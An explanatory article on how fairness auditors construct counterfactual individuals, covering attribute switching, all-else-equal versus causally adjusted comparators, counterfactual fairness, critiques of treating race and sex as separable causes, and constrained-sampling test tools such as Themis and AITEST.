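# Counterfactual individuals in fairness audits: constrained sampling, nearest-neighbour matching and their limits

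## What auditors ask when they build a counterfactual person

A fairness audit tests whether a decision system, such as one that scores loan applications or sorts résumés, treats people differently because of a *protected attribute*. This is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that the law or the auditor bars from influencing the decision. In many audits, the auditor takes a real person's data, prepares a second version in which the person has another sex or race, gives both to the system and checks whether the decision changes. The person in the second version does not exist, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what that person's data should contain.

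*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Workday to face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, and that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software.

### The question and the missing record

Auditors who build a counterfactual person ask whether the model would have made a different decision if this person had belonged to another group. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024, *Mutatis Mutandis*) find a question of this form behind every discrimination claim, and Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019, *FlipTest*) base a testing method on a question worded almost the same way.

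An auditor starts with a person's observed data, the *factual record* (x, a), where a is the value of the protected attribute and x is everything else. The auditor then adds a *counterfactual record* (x′, a′), with a′ different from a, which should describe the same person in the other group. The two records form an *audit pair*. If the model h gives them different decisions, the pair is a *flip*.

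No dataset contains both a person and their counterfactual, because each person has only one history. When the decision-maker is a human employer, the auditor lacks both the applicant's other self and the employer's decision about that other self. When it is a model, the auditor lacks only the counterfactual record. Even with *query-only* (or *black-box*) access, which lets them submit records and read the outputs but not inspect the model's workings, they can get a decision on any record they can write down. But a woman's file does not show what her employment history would look like had she been a man, or whether that question has a single answer. An auditor therefore always has to rely on a constructed x′, and a flip is only as reliable as that construction.

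(A flip is also not a verdict. Black and colleagues treat flips as a starting point for investigation, since a difference in outcomes can have a lawful justification, e.g. a real requirement of the job.)

### Why group averages do not answer it

An easier test needs no counterfactual person at all. The auditor sorts the model's past decisions by group and compares the rates. *Statistical parity*, the simplest such criterion, holds when a favourable decision is equally probable in both groups:

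P(h favourable | A = a) = P(h favourable | A = a′)

In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) class this as group fairness. They contrast it with individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for similar people.

A model can satisfy the equation and still treat individuals badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes several ways this can happen. A firm that expects an audit of its interview lists can invite the right number of minority candidates without trying to pick the strongest. An advertiser can show an advertisement to both groups at equal rates, but choose people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are unlikely to want it in the other.

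Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) illustrated the failure in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* with a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, each with a sex, a number of years of work experience and a hair length. Past hiring depended only on experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men, so a model trained on past hiring heavily favoured men. They then applied a training method that pushes men's and women's hiring rates together. The method uses each applicant's sex during training, but the finished model receives only experience and hair length. The hiring rates came out nearly equal because long-haired applicants gained and short-haired applicants lost. The model turned down several women with 12 or more years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, because their hair was short.

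Group rates can also mislead in the opposite direction. The unconstrained model in the same simulation fails parity by a wide margin, yet it gives the same answer to a man and a woman with equal experience. Whether this equal treatment makes the model fair depends on why the women have less experience, which hiring rates don't show. The reason determines whether the imagined man should keep the woman's 5 years of experience (an all-else-equal comparator) or have more (an adjusted comparator).

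Dwork and colleagues proposed to compare individuals directly. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the task at hand, and let M(x) be the probabilities with which the classifier assigns person x to each outcome. Fairness then requires, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The trouble is d. Somebody has to say how alike two applicants are, and the paper itself counts justifying the availability of such a measure among the most challenging parts of the framework. A counterfactual record looks like a way around this, because (as Álvarez and Ruggieri remark) nobody resembles a person more than that same person does. The escape is only partial. As soon as x′ differs from x in anything besides the protected attribute, somebody must again say how much difference is compatible with its being the same applicant.

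### The résumé experiment

Economists faced the same problem with human employers long before anyone audited a model. Surveys show that White and Black workers with similar recorded skills fare differently. But employers see more of an applicant than a survey records, so the gap might come from something the survey missed. One older remedy was to send matched actors to interviews. Critics objected that no two actors are alike in every respect and that the actors knew the study's purpose.

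A *correspondence study* sends written applications instead of people. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They created these by altering real résumés, then sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. They typically sent each advertiser two résumés from each pool, randomly assigning a distinctively White name to one and a distinctively African-American name to the other. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979. They also asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and discarded names that people didn't associate with the expected race.

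Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. Eight more years of experience would have raised an applicant's callback rate by about the same 3.2 percentage points. Stronger credentials raised the rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for résumés with White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for those with African-American names.

Because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, only the names can explain the gap. This is a slightly narrower result than "the gap is due to race". As they acknowledge, some employers may not have noticed the name, and many African-Americans do not have a racially distinctive one. The result is also about averages. Each employer received four different résumés, never the same one under two names, so the experiment cannot identify a particular applicant whom a particular employer would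 have called under another name.

An auditor can give a model two profiles that differ in only one attribute and compare its answers. This design has since spread to language models, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces name-based audits of these models back to labour economics. Gao and colleagues asked fourteen language models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a White-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name.

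The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, flipped on 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. In 953 of them the White name got the yes, and in 443 the Black name did. The group gap is what remains after the two counts cancel:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

So nearly three times as many pairs flipped as the two-point gap reflects. If names only added noise, flips would split about evenly between the two directions, so the uneven split is evidence of a preference. Among the later models, the gap was either indistinguishable from zero or in favour of Black names. The four with no detectable gap would pass a group test, even though each flipped on at least 547 pairs. Some of those answers might have changed with any new name, and the counts alone do not show which changes were reactions to race.

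### When there is nothing to switch

The natural way to imitate the résumé experiment in tabular data is *attribute switching*, which means copying a record, changing the entry for sex or race, and leaving everything else the same. Chen and colleagues include a fairness definition that requires the model's decision to stay the same after this switch.

To apply this test to the hair-length model, an auditor might take the file of a short-haired woman with 12 years of experience, change "female" to "male" and submit it again. The model has no input for sex, so the two queries are identical. The test therefore finds zero flips, for her and for every other applicant, whatever the model has learned. Black and colleagues use this simulation to show why switching the recorded sex is not an option for such a model. The model responds to sex through hair length, which is a *proxy*, a feature that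 carries information about the protected attribute. A postcode can be a proxy for race.

Lipton and colleagues also consider the extreme case in which the other features, x, completely determine the protected attribute, so that a = g(x) for some function g. Any rule f(x, a) that uses the attribute openly then makes the same decisions as f(x, g(x)), which takes only x as input. A model of the second kind could discriminate to any degree and still pass every test that switches the attribute. Features rarely determine the attribute completely in practice, but they often do so partially, which was enough for the short-haired women to lose their jobs. If anything, the law makes models that leave out the attribute more likely. Álvarez and Ruggieri note that models in the European Union may not currently take protected attributes as inputs, so the column an auditor would switch is often absent.

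An auditor therefore needs counterfactual records in which more than one entry can change.

### Another use of the same word

Most software that alters records in sensible ways is designed to produce counterfactual explanations rather than to audit for fairness. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a *counterfactual explanation* as one that tells a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the paper's example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal explanation describes the smallest possible change.

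An explanation searches all records x′ with h(x′) ≠ h(x) for the one closest to x. An audit instead fixes the change from a to a′, constructs the record without regard to h, and only then looks at the outcome. Using the explanation's search for an audit would be a serious mistake, because every successful search returns a record with a different decision.

The features that may change also differ. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lists the usual requirements for an explanation: it must change the model's decision, have realistic values, stay close to the original, and alter only features that the person can feasibly modify. Income meets the last requirement, but race does not. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) therefore classify such methods as part of the study of recourse (how a person could obtain a different result), separate from fairness auditing.

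### What the record has to satisfy

Counterfactual records must be realistic and close to the original in audits as well as in explanations, though for different reasons. An audit needs plausible records because testing a model on an impossible person reveals little about how it treats possible ones. *FairLay-ML* (2024), a tool for finding unfairness in software, gives the standard example of an implausible record, in which sex is changed from male to female but the entry "Husband" remains. Popoola and Sheppard raise the same objection to changing race while keeping the postcode, since segregation may make that combination rare or absent in the real population. The record must also stay close to the original, because otherwise the audit compares two substantially different people.

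In an audit, unlike in an explanation, every difference between the two records must result from the protected attribute. If the imagined man also has larger savings for reasons unrelated to his sex, a change in the model's decision may be due to the savings. *TabChange* (Dahal et al., 2026) states this as a condition of validity for fairness testing and requires that related features receive the necessary adjustments and no others.

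These demands can conflict, and Dahal and colleagues measured by how much on a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. They changed each test applicant's age category by three methods and counted a new record as natural if it obeyed rules mined from the data. Attribute switching, which changes only the age category, moved records by a distance of 1.41, the least possible under their encoding, but only 43% of the new records were natural. A diffusion model, which adds noise to a record and then removes it under the new age category, produced slightly more natural records (45.5%) but moved them further, by 3.45 on average. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then rebuilds all of it, here for the new age category, raised the natural share to 79%, at an average distance of 8.08. Most of that distance comes from changes to features other than age, and neither the distance nor the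 natural share shows which of those features should have changed.

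## Two meanings of "the same person": all else equal, or adjusted

Which features should change along with the protected attribute depends on what the auditor means by "the same person". Álvarez and Ruggieri separate two meanings with an invented case. A university grants tenure purely on the number of papers a researcher has published. It turns down Clara, who has 12, and she claims sex discrimination. It also turns down Mike, who has 12 papers too, so her claim fails if he is the right man to compare her with. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that parenthood reduces mothers' publications more than fathers'. Vincent has 18 papers and recently received tenure. If Clara would have published about six more papers had she not been a mother, Vincent is roughly who she would have been as a man, and her claim looks sound.

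Mike is the *all-else-equal comparator*. For a factual record (x, a), this is any record (x′, a′) that satisfies

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and a′ ≠ a

where d measures distance on the unprotected features alone and ε is a small tolerance. The record may belong to a real person or an invented one. With ε = 0, the two people differ only in the protected attribute, which is what attribute switching produces.

Vincent is the *adjusted comparator*. Here the auditor first works out what Clara's features would have been in the other group, and only then measures the distance:

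d(g(x, a), x′) ≤ ε and a′ ≠ a

The function g adjusts the other features for the change in the protected attribute. If the protected attribute has no influence on them, g changes nothing and the two comparators are the same. The difficulty now lies in specifying g. Clara's file doesn't establish that motherhood reduced her output by six papers rather than three, and the story doesn't tell us what the university would have done with a man who had 15.

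### Computing an adjusted record

A common way to build g is with a *structural causal model*, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has observed variables, such as sex and salary, and unobserved background factors (written U) that none of the observed variables cause. It also has one equation for each observed variable, which states how its causes and its own background factor produce it. The model's *causal graph* has an arrow from every cause to its effect and normally may not contain loops.

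The following loan example simplifies one from Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, a paper by the same two researchers. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men. In this imaginary society,

salary = U1 − 15,000 × A

balance = 0.3 × salary + U2 − 1,200 × A

and a bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × balance exceeds 225,000. The bank's rule does not use sex. A woman with a salary of 90,000 and a balance of 26,000 scores 220,000, and the bank rejects her. A man with the same salary and balance also scores 220,000, so her all-else-equal comparator gives no flip.

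Computing her adjusted comparator takes three steps.

1. *Abduction* means inferring her background factors from her record. Her U1 is 90,000 + 15,000 = 105,000, and her U2 is 26,000 − 0.3 × 90,000 + 1,200 = 200.
2. *Action* means setting A to 0 and leaving the other equations alone.
3. *Prediction* means running the equations again with her own U1 and U2. Her salary becomes 105,000 and her balance 0.3 × 105,000 + 200 = 31,700.

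The adjusted record scores 263,500 and the bank approves it, so this audit pair is a flip. In the original simulation, where the two penalties vary randomly from woman to woman around roughly these averages, 376 of the 1,712 female applicants flip when the researchers compare them with their adjusted records. (The paper's own test, counterfactual situation testing, goes on to look for real men who resemble the adjusted record.)

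Adjustment doesn't guarantee a different decision. Alvarez and Ruggieri introduce their method with a woman who earns 35,000. Her adjusted record has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, which come to about 120,000 under the bank's rule, so the bank would have rejected her as a man too.

This calculation holds the two background factors fixed. The man who earns 90,000 has a U1 of 90,000, while the woman who earns 90,000 has a U1 of 105,000, so under these equations he is a different person with the same record. "The same person" can therefore mean the same record or the same background factors, and an auditor has to choose between these meanings wherever the attribute influences the record.

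### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the adjusted comparison into a criterion for models. Write Ŷ(A←a′) for the decision a model would make about a person after the three steps have set A to a′. The model is *counterfactually fair* if, for every record (x, a), every decision y and every other value a′,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

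Both sides condition on the same observed record because both describe the same person. Setting A to its actual value gives back the factual record, so the left side describes how the model treats the person as she is, and the right side describes how it treats her adjusted counterpart. The criterion uses probabilities because the record may leave her background factors uncertain. In the loan example, the record determines these factors, and the probability of approval is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the bank's rule violates the criterion.

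The criterion applies to each person individually. Kusner and colleagues rejected a weaker version based on average effects because gains for some people could cancel losses for others, as they can with group rates.

They also proved that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the protected attribute doesn't influence. The protected attribute influences both salary and balance, which leaves U1 and U2. The bank could decide on U1 and U2 alone by adding 43,500 points to every woman's score, which exactly cancels the two penalties. Our applicant and her adjusted counterpart would then both score 263,500. But under attribute switching, changing only "female" to "male" removes the 43,500 points, so the score falls to 220,000 and the decision changes. The bank's original rule therefore passes the all-else-equal test and fails the adjusted one, while the corrected rule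 fails the first and passes the second. Running the audit more carefully wouldn't reconcile these results, because the two tests define fairness differently.

The choice also matters on real data. Kusner and colleagues popularised a survey of 21,790 US law students that records race, sex, undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores. Alvarez and Ruggieri added an imaginary admissions rule, 0.6 × grades + 0.4 × test score, with a cut-off of 20.8 taken from a top law school's entry figures. In the fitted model, being non-white lowers the average grade by 0.22 and the test score by 4.64, while being female raises the grade by 0.13 and lowers the test score by 0.61. Adjustment therefore adds about 2 points to a non-white applicant's total and less than 0.2 to a woman's. Using adjusted records, Alvarez and Ruggieri found 231 flips for race (6.6% of non-white applicants) and 56 for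 sex (0.6% of women). Attribute switching would have produced none, because the rule uses neither race nor sex.

### The objection that race and sex cannot change alone

Courts and statisticians have often asked the question with all else held equal. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), Pearl supported his causal theory of discrimination with a line from an American employment case about whether the employer would have treated an employee of a different race the same way if everything else had been the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) reports the view that this formula is conceptually mistaken because it treats race as skin type alone.

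The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes that criticism in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). She argues that even if someone could change a person's race at the moment of, say, a police stop, the effect would not be what we mean by discrimination. This differs from the more familiar objection to treating race as a cause, which is that nobody can make such a change. Race has shaped a Black applicant's schooling, job history and neighbourhood, and it shapes how other people read each of those facts. A white applicant with an identical file has not lived the same life, so comparing two "otherwise identical" people already assumes that race can be separated from the rest of a person's life.

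*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extended the argument to causal graphs in general. It starts from *modularity*, the assumption that each equation describes a separate mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. The action step above, which set A to 0 and kept the 0.3, depends on this assumption.

Modularity requires sex to be distinct from its effects. The running example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual causal graph has an arrow from sex directly to admission and a path from sex through department choice to admission. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst imagines changing applicants' sex while keeping their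 choice of department fixed. This makes sense only if sex would still be what it is without its usual connection to that choice.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this because they think some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare sex to Catholicism. Believing in the resurrection of Christ and attending Mass do not cause someone to be Catholic, and being Catholic doesn't quite cause them either. They are at least part of what being Catholic is, so it would be odd to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from all of them. Likewise, they argue, the association between men and mathematics is part of what "male" and "female" mean in our society. Removing it would be like removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion with properties of its own.

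Their main argument for this view of sex is a comparison with earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects everyone with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but few people would put this in the same moral category as rejecting women, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society had steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics for generations, the same rejection would be discrimination in the full sense. On this view, the patterns that a causal graph lists as "effects of sex" are what make acting on sex a special kind of wrong. An analyst who removed them to find the pure effect of sex would also remove the reason for looking for that effect.

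The earlobe argument explains well why the law protects some traits and ignores others, but it is less clear that it establishes the stronger claim about what sex *is*. A history of lower pay could be the reason we protect women from discrimination and still be something that happened to women, rather than part of being one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that a full defence of their view of social categories lies outside their paper, and they leave open how to decide which features constitute a category. This matters because someone who thinks "woman" would mean the same thing if the pay gap closed tomorrow can go on treating salary as an effect of sex.

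They also concede that the objection applies to society as a whole and not to single cases. An auditor can easily describe to a decision-maker a Catholic who never attends Mass, or submit a man's file with a woman's work history. But if the objection is right, the auditor can't present the result as the effect of sex with all its social meaning removed.

### Three replies

Álvarez and Ruggieri accept much of Kohler-Hausmann's argument and describe the adjusted comparator as their response to it. If race or sex has shaped the rest of the file, changing it should change the rest of the file too. They add that she offers no alternative method, and that people who bring discrimination claims need some kind of evidence.

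This answers the complaint about otherwise identical people but not the one about modularity, because the adjusted record depends on modularity at least as heavily. To calculate our applicant's adjusted record, we assume that the link between salary and savings would still be 0.3 had she lived as a man. If that link differs between men and women, the calculation has changed one feature of being a woman and kept another.

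Kusner and colleagues have a better reply to this objection. They treat "setting sex to male" as shorthand for a long list of specific changes, each of which might be feasible separately even though nobody could make them all at once. The 15,000 is then the total of many concrete events, such as a lower starting offer or a missed promotion, and sex doesn't have to be a detachable property. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which events belong on the list.

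A third reply is to change only what the decision-maker perceives, rather than race itself. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), this is the predominant view in causal inference, and those who hold it commonly equate the effect of perceived race with unequal treatment based on race. It fits the résumé experiment well, since the name on a résumé changes what an employer perceives. It helps little with the bank's rule, which never receives anyone's sex, so an auditor has no perceived sex to alter.

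The critics' own proposals are harder to turn into an audit. Kohler-Hausmann holds that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so detecting discrimination requires both an account of the social practices behind a category and a moral theory of fair treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest diagrams that map what constitutes a category. Neither proposal helps an auditor choose which record to submit to the model, but both give a further reason not to conclude from a flip alone that the model discriminates.

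### When the unadjusted record is the right one

Álvarez and Ruggieri still recommend the all-else-equal comparator where the decision-maker cares only about a quality that should have nothing to do with the protected attribute. Their example is the orchestra audition. When US orchestras put a screen in front of candidates (some also laid carpet so that nobody would hear a woman's heels), the committee could hear candidates play without seeing them. There is nothing to adjust in this case because the committee is judging the sound, which the screen doesn't change.

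The case is also strong where the feature is a real qualification, even one that past unfairness has shaped. Our loan applicant has to make her repayments out of her actual income of 90,000 a year, not the 105,000 her adjusted counterpart would have. Alvarez and Ruggieri grant that a bank might well persuade a court that it needs to use income and balance, and that society has an interest in banks staying solvent and borrowers staying out of bankruptcy. European Union law allows for this argument. In principle, a decision-maker can never justify direct discrimination, which uses the protected attribute itself. But it can justify indirect discrimination, which uses an apparently neutral feature that disadvantages a group, by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Roughly speaking, the all-else-equal comparator tests for direct discrimination and the adjusted comparator for indirect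 discrimination.

An auditor who adjusts everything will also find flips almost wherever society is unequal. In the loan example, adjustment adds 43,500 points to every woman's score, so every woman who scores more than 181,500 and at most 225,000 flips. Any bank that rewards higher salaries would produce such a band. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that their test can sound like a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in settings already known to be biased. They defend it as a way to document that the bank's inputs are not neutral, and leave the justification to a later stage.

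An auditor can also adjust some features and keep others. In the *path-dependent* version of Kusner and colleagues' criterion, the auditor decides which paths from the protected attribute to the decision are unfair and holds fixed the features that lie on none of them. Suppose the auditor decides that salary is a legitimate qualification but that the separate 1,200 penalty on women's balances is unfair. The comparator then keeps the salary of 90,000 and has a balance of 0.3 × 90,000 + 200 = 27,200.

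| Record submitted to the bank | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman as observed | 90,000 | 26,000 | 220,000 | Reject |
| All-else-equal comparator | 90,000 | 26,000 | 220,000 | Reject |
| Salary kept, balance adjusted | 90,000 | 27,200 | 226,000 | Approve |
| Fully adjusted comparator | 105,000 | 31,700 | 263,500 | Approve |

Deciding which features to keep is a moral judgement, and in the Berkeley case people disagree about it while accepting the same admissions figures. Kusner and colleagues consider the higher rejection rate for women acceptable if applicants control their choice of course. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that mathematics counting as a male subject is the very problem that anti-discrimination law should address.

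### What the adjusted record takes for granted

The applicant in the table is an easy case, because her score is only 5,000 points below the cut-off. In general, adjustment adds

2.5 × (salary penalty) + 5 × (balance penalty)

to a woman's score, since every unit of salary counts once directly and another 1.5 times through the balance. Even if the salary penalty were zero, she would reach 226,000 and flip.

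A woman with a salary of 80,000 and a balance of 22,000 scores 190,000, and the bank rejects her. If the salary penalty is 15,000, her adjusted record has a salary of 95,000 and a balance of 27,700. It scores 233,500, and the bank approves it. If the penalty is 10,000 and nothing else changes, the adjusted record has a salary of 90,000 and a balance of 26,200. It scores 221,000, and the bank rejects it. The decision changes at a penalty of 11,600. The bank, its rule and the woman's file are the same in both calculations, so the audit's finding about the bank depends on a figure that describes the labour market.

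The obvious way to get that number is to compare the salaries of male and female applicants, but this works only if no unrecorded factor is linked to both sex and salary. Suppose the men who apply to this bank are older than the women, and age accounts for 5,000 of the 15,000 gap. Then the right penalty is 10,000 and the flip was an error. Like most researchers in this area, Alvarez and Ruggieri assume there are no hidden common causes, but they warn that this assumption is particularly deceptive because it is so hard to test.

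Some hidden causes distort only the partly adjusted record. For example, having wealthy parents might raise both a person's salary and their savings, which could lead a regression to estimate the link between salary and balance as 0.5 instead of 0.3. The fully adjusted record would stay the same, because the regression must still match the average gap of 5,700 between men's and women's balances. The separate balance penalty of 1,200 would become a bonus of 1,800, leaving the total adjustment unchanged. But the partly adjusted record in the table keeps the salary, so only the false bonus would be removed. The balance would then fall to 24,200 and the score to 211,000, and the flip would disappear. Partial adjustment is often the most morally defensible choice, but it needs the causal graph to be right in more detail.

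The abduction step also requires that the record reveal the background factors. In the example, subtraction recovers the exact value of U1 because every woman loses the same 15,000. If the penalty varies, as in the original simulation, one woman earning 80,000 may have lost 10,000 and another 20,000, but their records look alike. The auditor can then compute only a range of adjusted records for each woman, and the decision flips for some of those records but not others.

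Even perfect data on everyone wouldn't show what a particular woman would have earned as a man. Suppose that women's salaries average 90,000 and men's 105,000, and that both have the same symmetric spread around their averages. One possible equation moves every woman up by 15,000, so a woman on 80,000 would have earned 95,000 as a man. Another reverses the order, so the same woman, who earns 10,000 less than the average woman, would have earned 10,000 more than the average man, or 115,000. The second equation is hard to believe, but both produce the same distribution of salaries for men and for women. Even an experiment that somehow assigned sex at random couldn't show which is right, because each person would still live only one of the two lives. Kusner and colleagues note that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and advise treating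 the untestable parts as conjectures. The usual practice of adding the background factor as a separate term in each equation rules out the reversed order by assumption.

Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that there is no true causal model for an auditor to find. They regard the model as a set of assumptions that the parties to a dispute need to agree on, and its main virtue as making those assumptions visible. That is reasonable, but a bank and a rejected applicant have every incentive to disagree about the salary penalty. Where several models are plausible, Kusner and colleagues point to follow-up work that requires approximate fairness under all of them at once. An auditor can do something similar by reporting how far a coefficient can move before the verdict changes. The flip holds for the woman on 90,000 at any salary penalty of zero or more, but for the woman on 80,000 only above 11,600.

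## Constrained sampling and what makes a record realistic

An auditor can use a structural causal model to determine what to put in the counterfactual record, but only if someone can defend the model's equations. Most fairness-testing tools built by software engineers require much less. They generate large numbers of applicants, switch each one's protected attribute and count how often the decision changes, so nobody has to estimate a salary penalty. The generated applicants still have to resemble people who might apply, and "realistic" can mean at least three things.

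### Three levels of realism

The weakest requirement, *permitted values*, is that each entry, taken by itself, is one its column allows. This rules out an age of 250 but not a 19-year-old with 15 years of work experience, because each of those values is allowed in its own column.

*Consistent combinations* adds rules that link columns. The rule "experience cannot exceed age minus 16" removes the 19-year-old, and a rule linking sex to family role removes the female "Husband" mentioned earlier. But these rules don't catch records that are consistent but very unusual, such as a 58-year-old kitchen porter with a doctorate, 40 years of experience and a million pounds in savings. Such a person may well exist, but a bank could go years without seeing one.

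The porter's record fails the requirement of *joint plausibility*. A record is jointly plausible if p(x | a), which measures how common the features x are among people in group a, is not too low. An auditor might exclude anything rarer than the rarest 1% of real records in that group. Plausibility depends on the group because a record that is common among men can be rare among women.

A set of records can also be unrealistic even when every record in it is plausible. For example, a thousand records of ordinary accountants may each be plausible, but together they do not resemble the population.

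A program that learns its rules from data can treat rare records as impossible. In *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Saha, Aggarwal and Hans (2021) criticise random generators for producing married people under 20 even when the training data contains none, but some 19-year-olds are married. A tool that forbids whatever is missing from the data will exclude some real people, and a model may well perform badly on them.

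### Why impossible people mislead an audit

A hypothetical recruitment model invites anyone with at least 10 years of experience. For men, it uses the experience listed in the file. For women, it uses the smaller of that number and their age minus 16. If nobody starts work before 16, the two formulas give the same result for every possible applicant, so the model treats men and women with otherwise identical files the same way.

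Suppose an auditor draws ages evenly from 18 to 65 and experience evenly from 0 to 49 years, then switches the sex in each record. The decision changes whenever the age is under 26 and the experience is 10 years or more, which happens in 13% of draws. The auditor would report substantial discrimination against women, although no real woman could be affected.

Trained models can get into this state without anyone designing them to. Training pushes a model towards the right answers on its data but does not constrain its output where there is no data, so two models that agree on every real applicant can disagree completely elsewhere.

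Unrealistic records can also hide flips. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, trained neural networks on four standard datasets and switched protected attributes both in random records and in the real ones. On census data, switching race changed the decision for 7.1% of random records but 16.3% of real ones. For age, the figures were 10.7% and 26.9%. (The differences were much smaller on the other three datasets.)

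Unrealistic records may still be worth testing. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*, warn that restricting a test to real-world inputs may conceal discrimination. One impossible applicant can be enough to show that a program uses sex, and the recruitment model above does use it, through a separate formula for women. The applicant pool may also change after the audit, so records that are unrealistic now could become realistic. But an impossible applicant doesn't help to establish how many people the model treats differently.

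### Drawing records under rules

Constrained sampling keeps the invented records within stated rules. The full procedure has six steps.

1. Write the rules, or learn them from data.
2. Draw a candidate record.
3. If it breaks a rule, either discard it and draw again (*rejection*) or change the offending entries (*repair*).
4. Build the counterfactual record, and check that against the rules too.
5. Submit both records to the model.
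6. Divide the number of flips by the number of pairs.

Rejection and repair produce different populations. The even draws above give 2,400 equally likely combinations of age and experience, of which 1,272 (53%) obey the rule that experience cannot exceed age minus 16. Rejection keeps those and discards the rest. Repair might cut any excessive experience down to the maximum for the person's age. This keeps every record, but 49% of the repaired records would then describe people who had worked every year since they were 16, compared with under 4% of the records left after rejection.

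Rejection also distorts the sample in this example. An 18-year-old can have only three of the 50 values for experience, whereas a 65-year-old can have any of them, so the surviving records contain nearly 17 times as many 65-year-olds as 18-year-olds. Rejection preserves the relative proportions of the possible candidates, so the surviving records have the right proportions only if those candidates already did. Each added rule also makes rejection slower, because fewer draws survive.

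A better approach is to draw the columns in order. The auditor draws an age from the applicants' actual age distribution, then an amount of experience from the values found among people of that age. Few of these records break the rule, and the proportions are roughly right.

### Themis and the random test

Galhotra and colleagues' tool, Themis, was the first automated fairness test for software that used machine learning, according to Chen and colleagues. Its only constraint on a record is that each value must come from a list the user supplies for that column. Themis draws from these lists with equal probability, then tries every other value of the protected attribute in each record. Its main score is the share of records for which at least one of these switches changes the decision.

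After r records with a flip share of p, Themis calculates a margin of error,

error = z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

where z depends on the desired confidence (1.96 for 95%), and it stops once the margin is small enough. With a flip share of 10% after 1,000 records, the margin is 1.9 percentage points. The number of columns doesn't appear in the formula. An auditor can't try every possible applicant, but estimating a share doesn't require it.

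Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 trained systems, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One was a decision tree that predicted high incomes from census data and was built to treat the sexes alike. Its rates of favourable decisions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, yet switching sex changed the decision for 11.27% of records, and switching race changed it for 38.40%.

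A record counts towards the score if any switch changes the decision, so adding attributes cannot lower the score. For this tree, it reached 77.2% for sex, race and marital status together. The paper also proves that the gap between group rates cannot exceed the flip share over the full set of inputs. For another system, however, it reports a gap of 8.90% and a flip share of 7.20%, so at least one of those estimates must be wrong.

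The larger problem is that values drawn evenly from the permitted ones don't follow the distribution of any real population. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that education and age are correlated, for example, so changing one without the other may produce unrepresentative inputs. Themis can also take an *operational profile*, a description of the inputs the system will meet in use, and measure the flip share on those. It gives no margin of error in that mode, because the result's accuracy depends on the profile's. The paper didn't evaluate this option, though it would be more useful to most auditors.

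### AITEST and learned rules

Saha and colleagues at IBM Research used a tool called AITEST to make the first record more realistic. It learns the frequency of each category and the range of each numerical column from the training data. If one of five standard curves fits a numerical column well enough, it also learns the shape of that column's distribution. It learns links between pairs of columns too, such as how often each level of education occurs among older women, or what range of salaries goes with each level of education.

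AITEST then arranges the columns in a graph, removes links until there are no loops, and fills in the columns one at a time. In the paper's toy example, salary comes last. AITEST draws a value from the salary distribution for the person's education and accepts it only if it falls in the range for their recorded intelligence. Users can override what the tool has learned, for example by asking for equal numbers of men and women when the training data has three men for every two women.

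AITEST learns links from categories to categories and from categories to numbers, but not between two numbers. Saha and colleagues reason that people who prepare training data usually remove columns that depend on others. But if age and experience are both stored as numbers, our 19-year-old with 15 years of work can pass. Putting ages into bands would help, but a band from 18 to 25 would still allow a 19-year-old as much experience as the oldest person in it.

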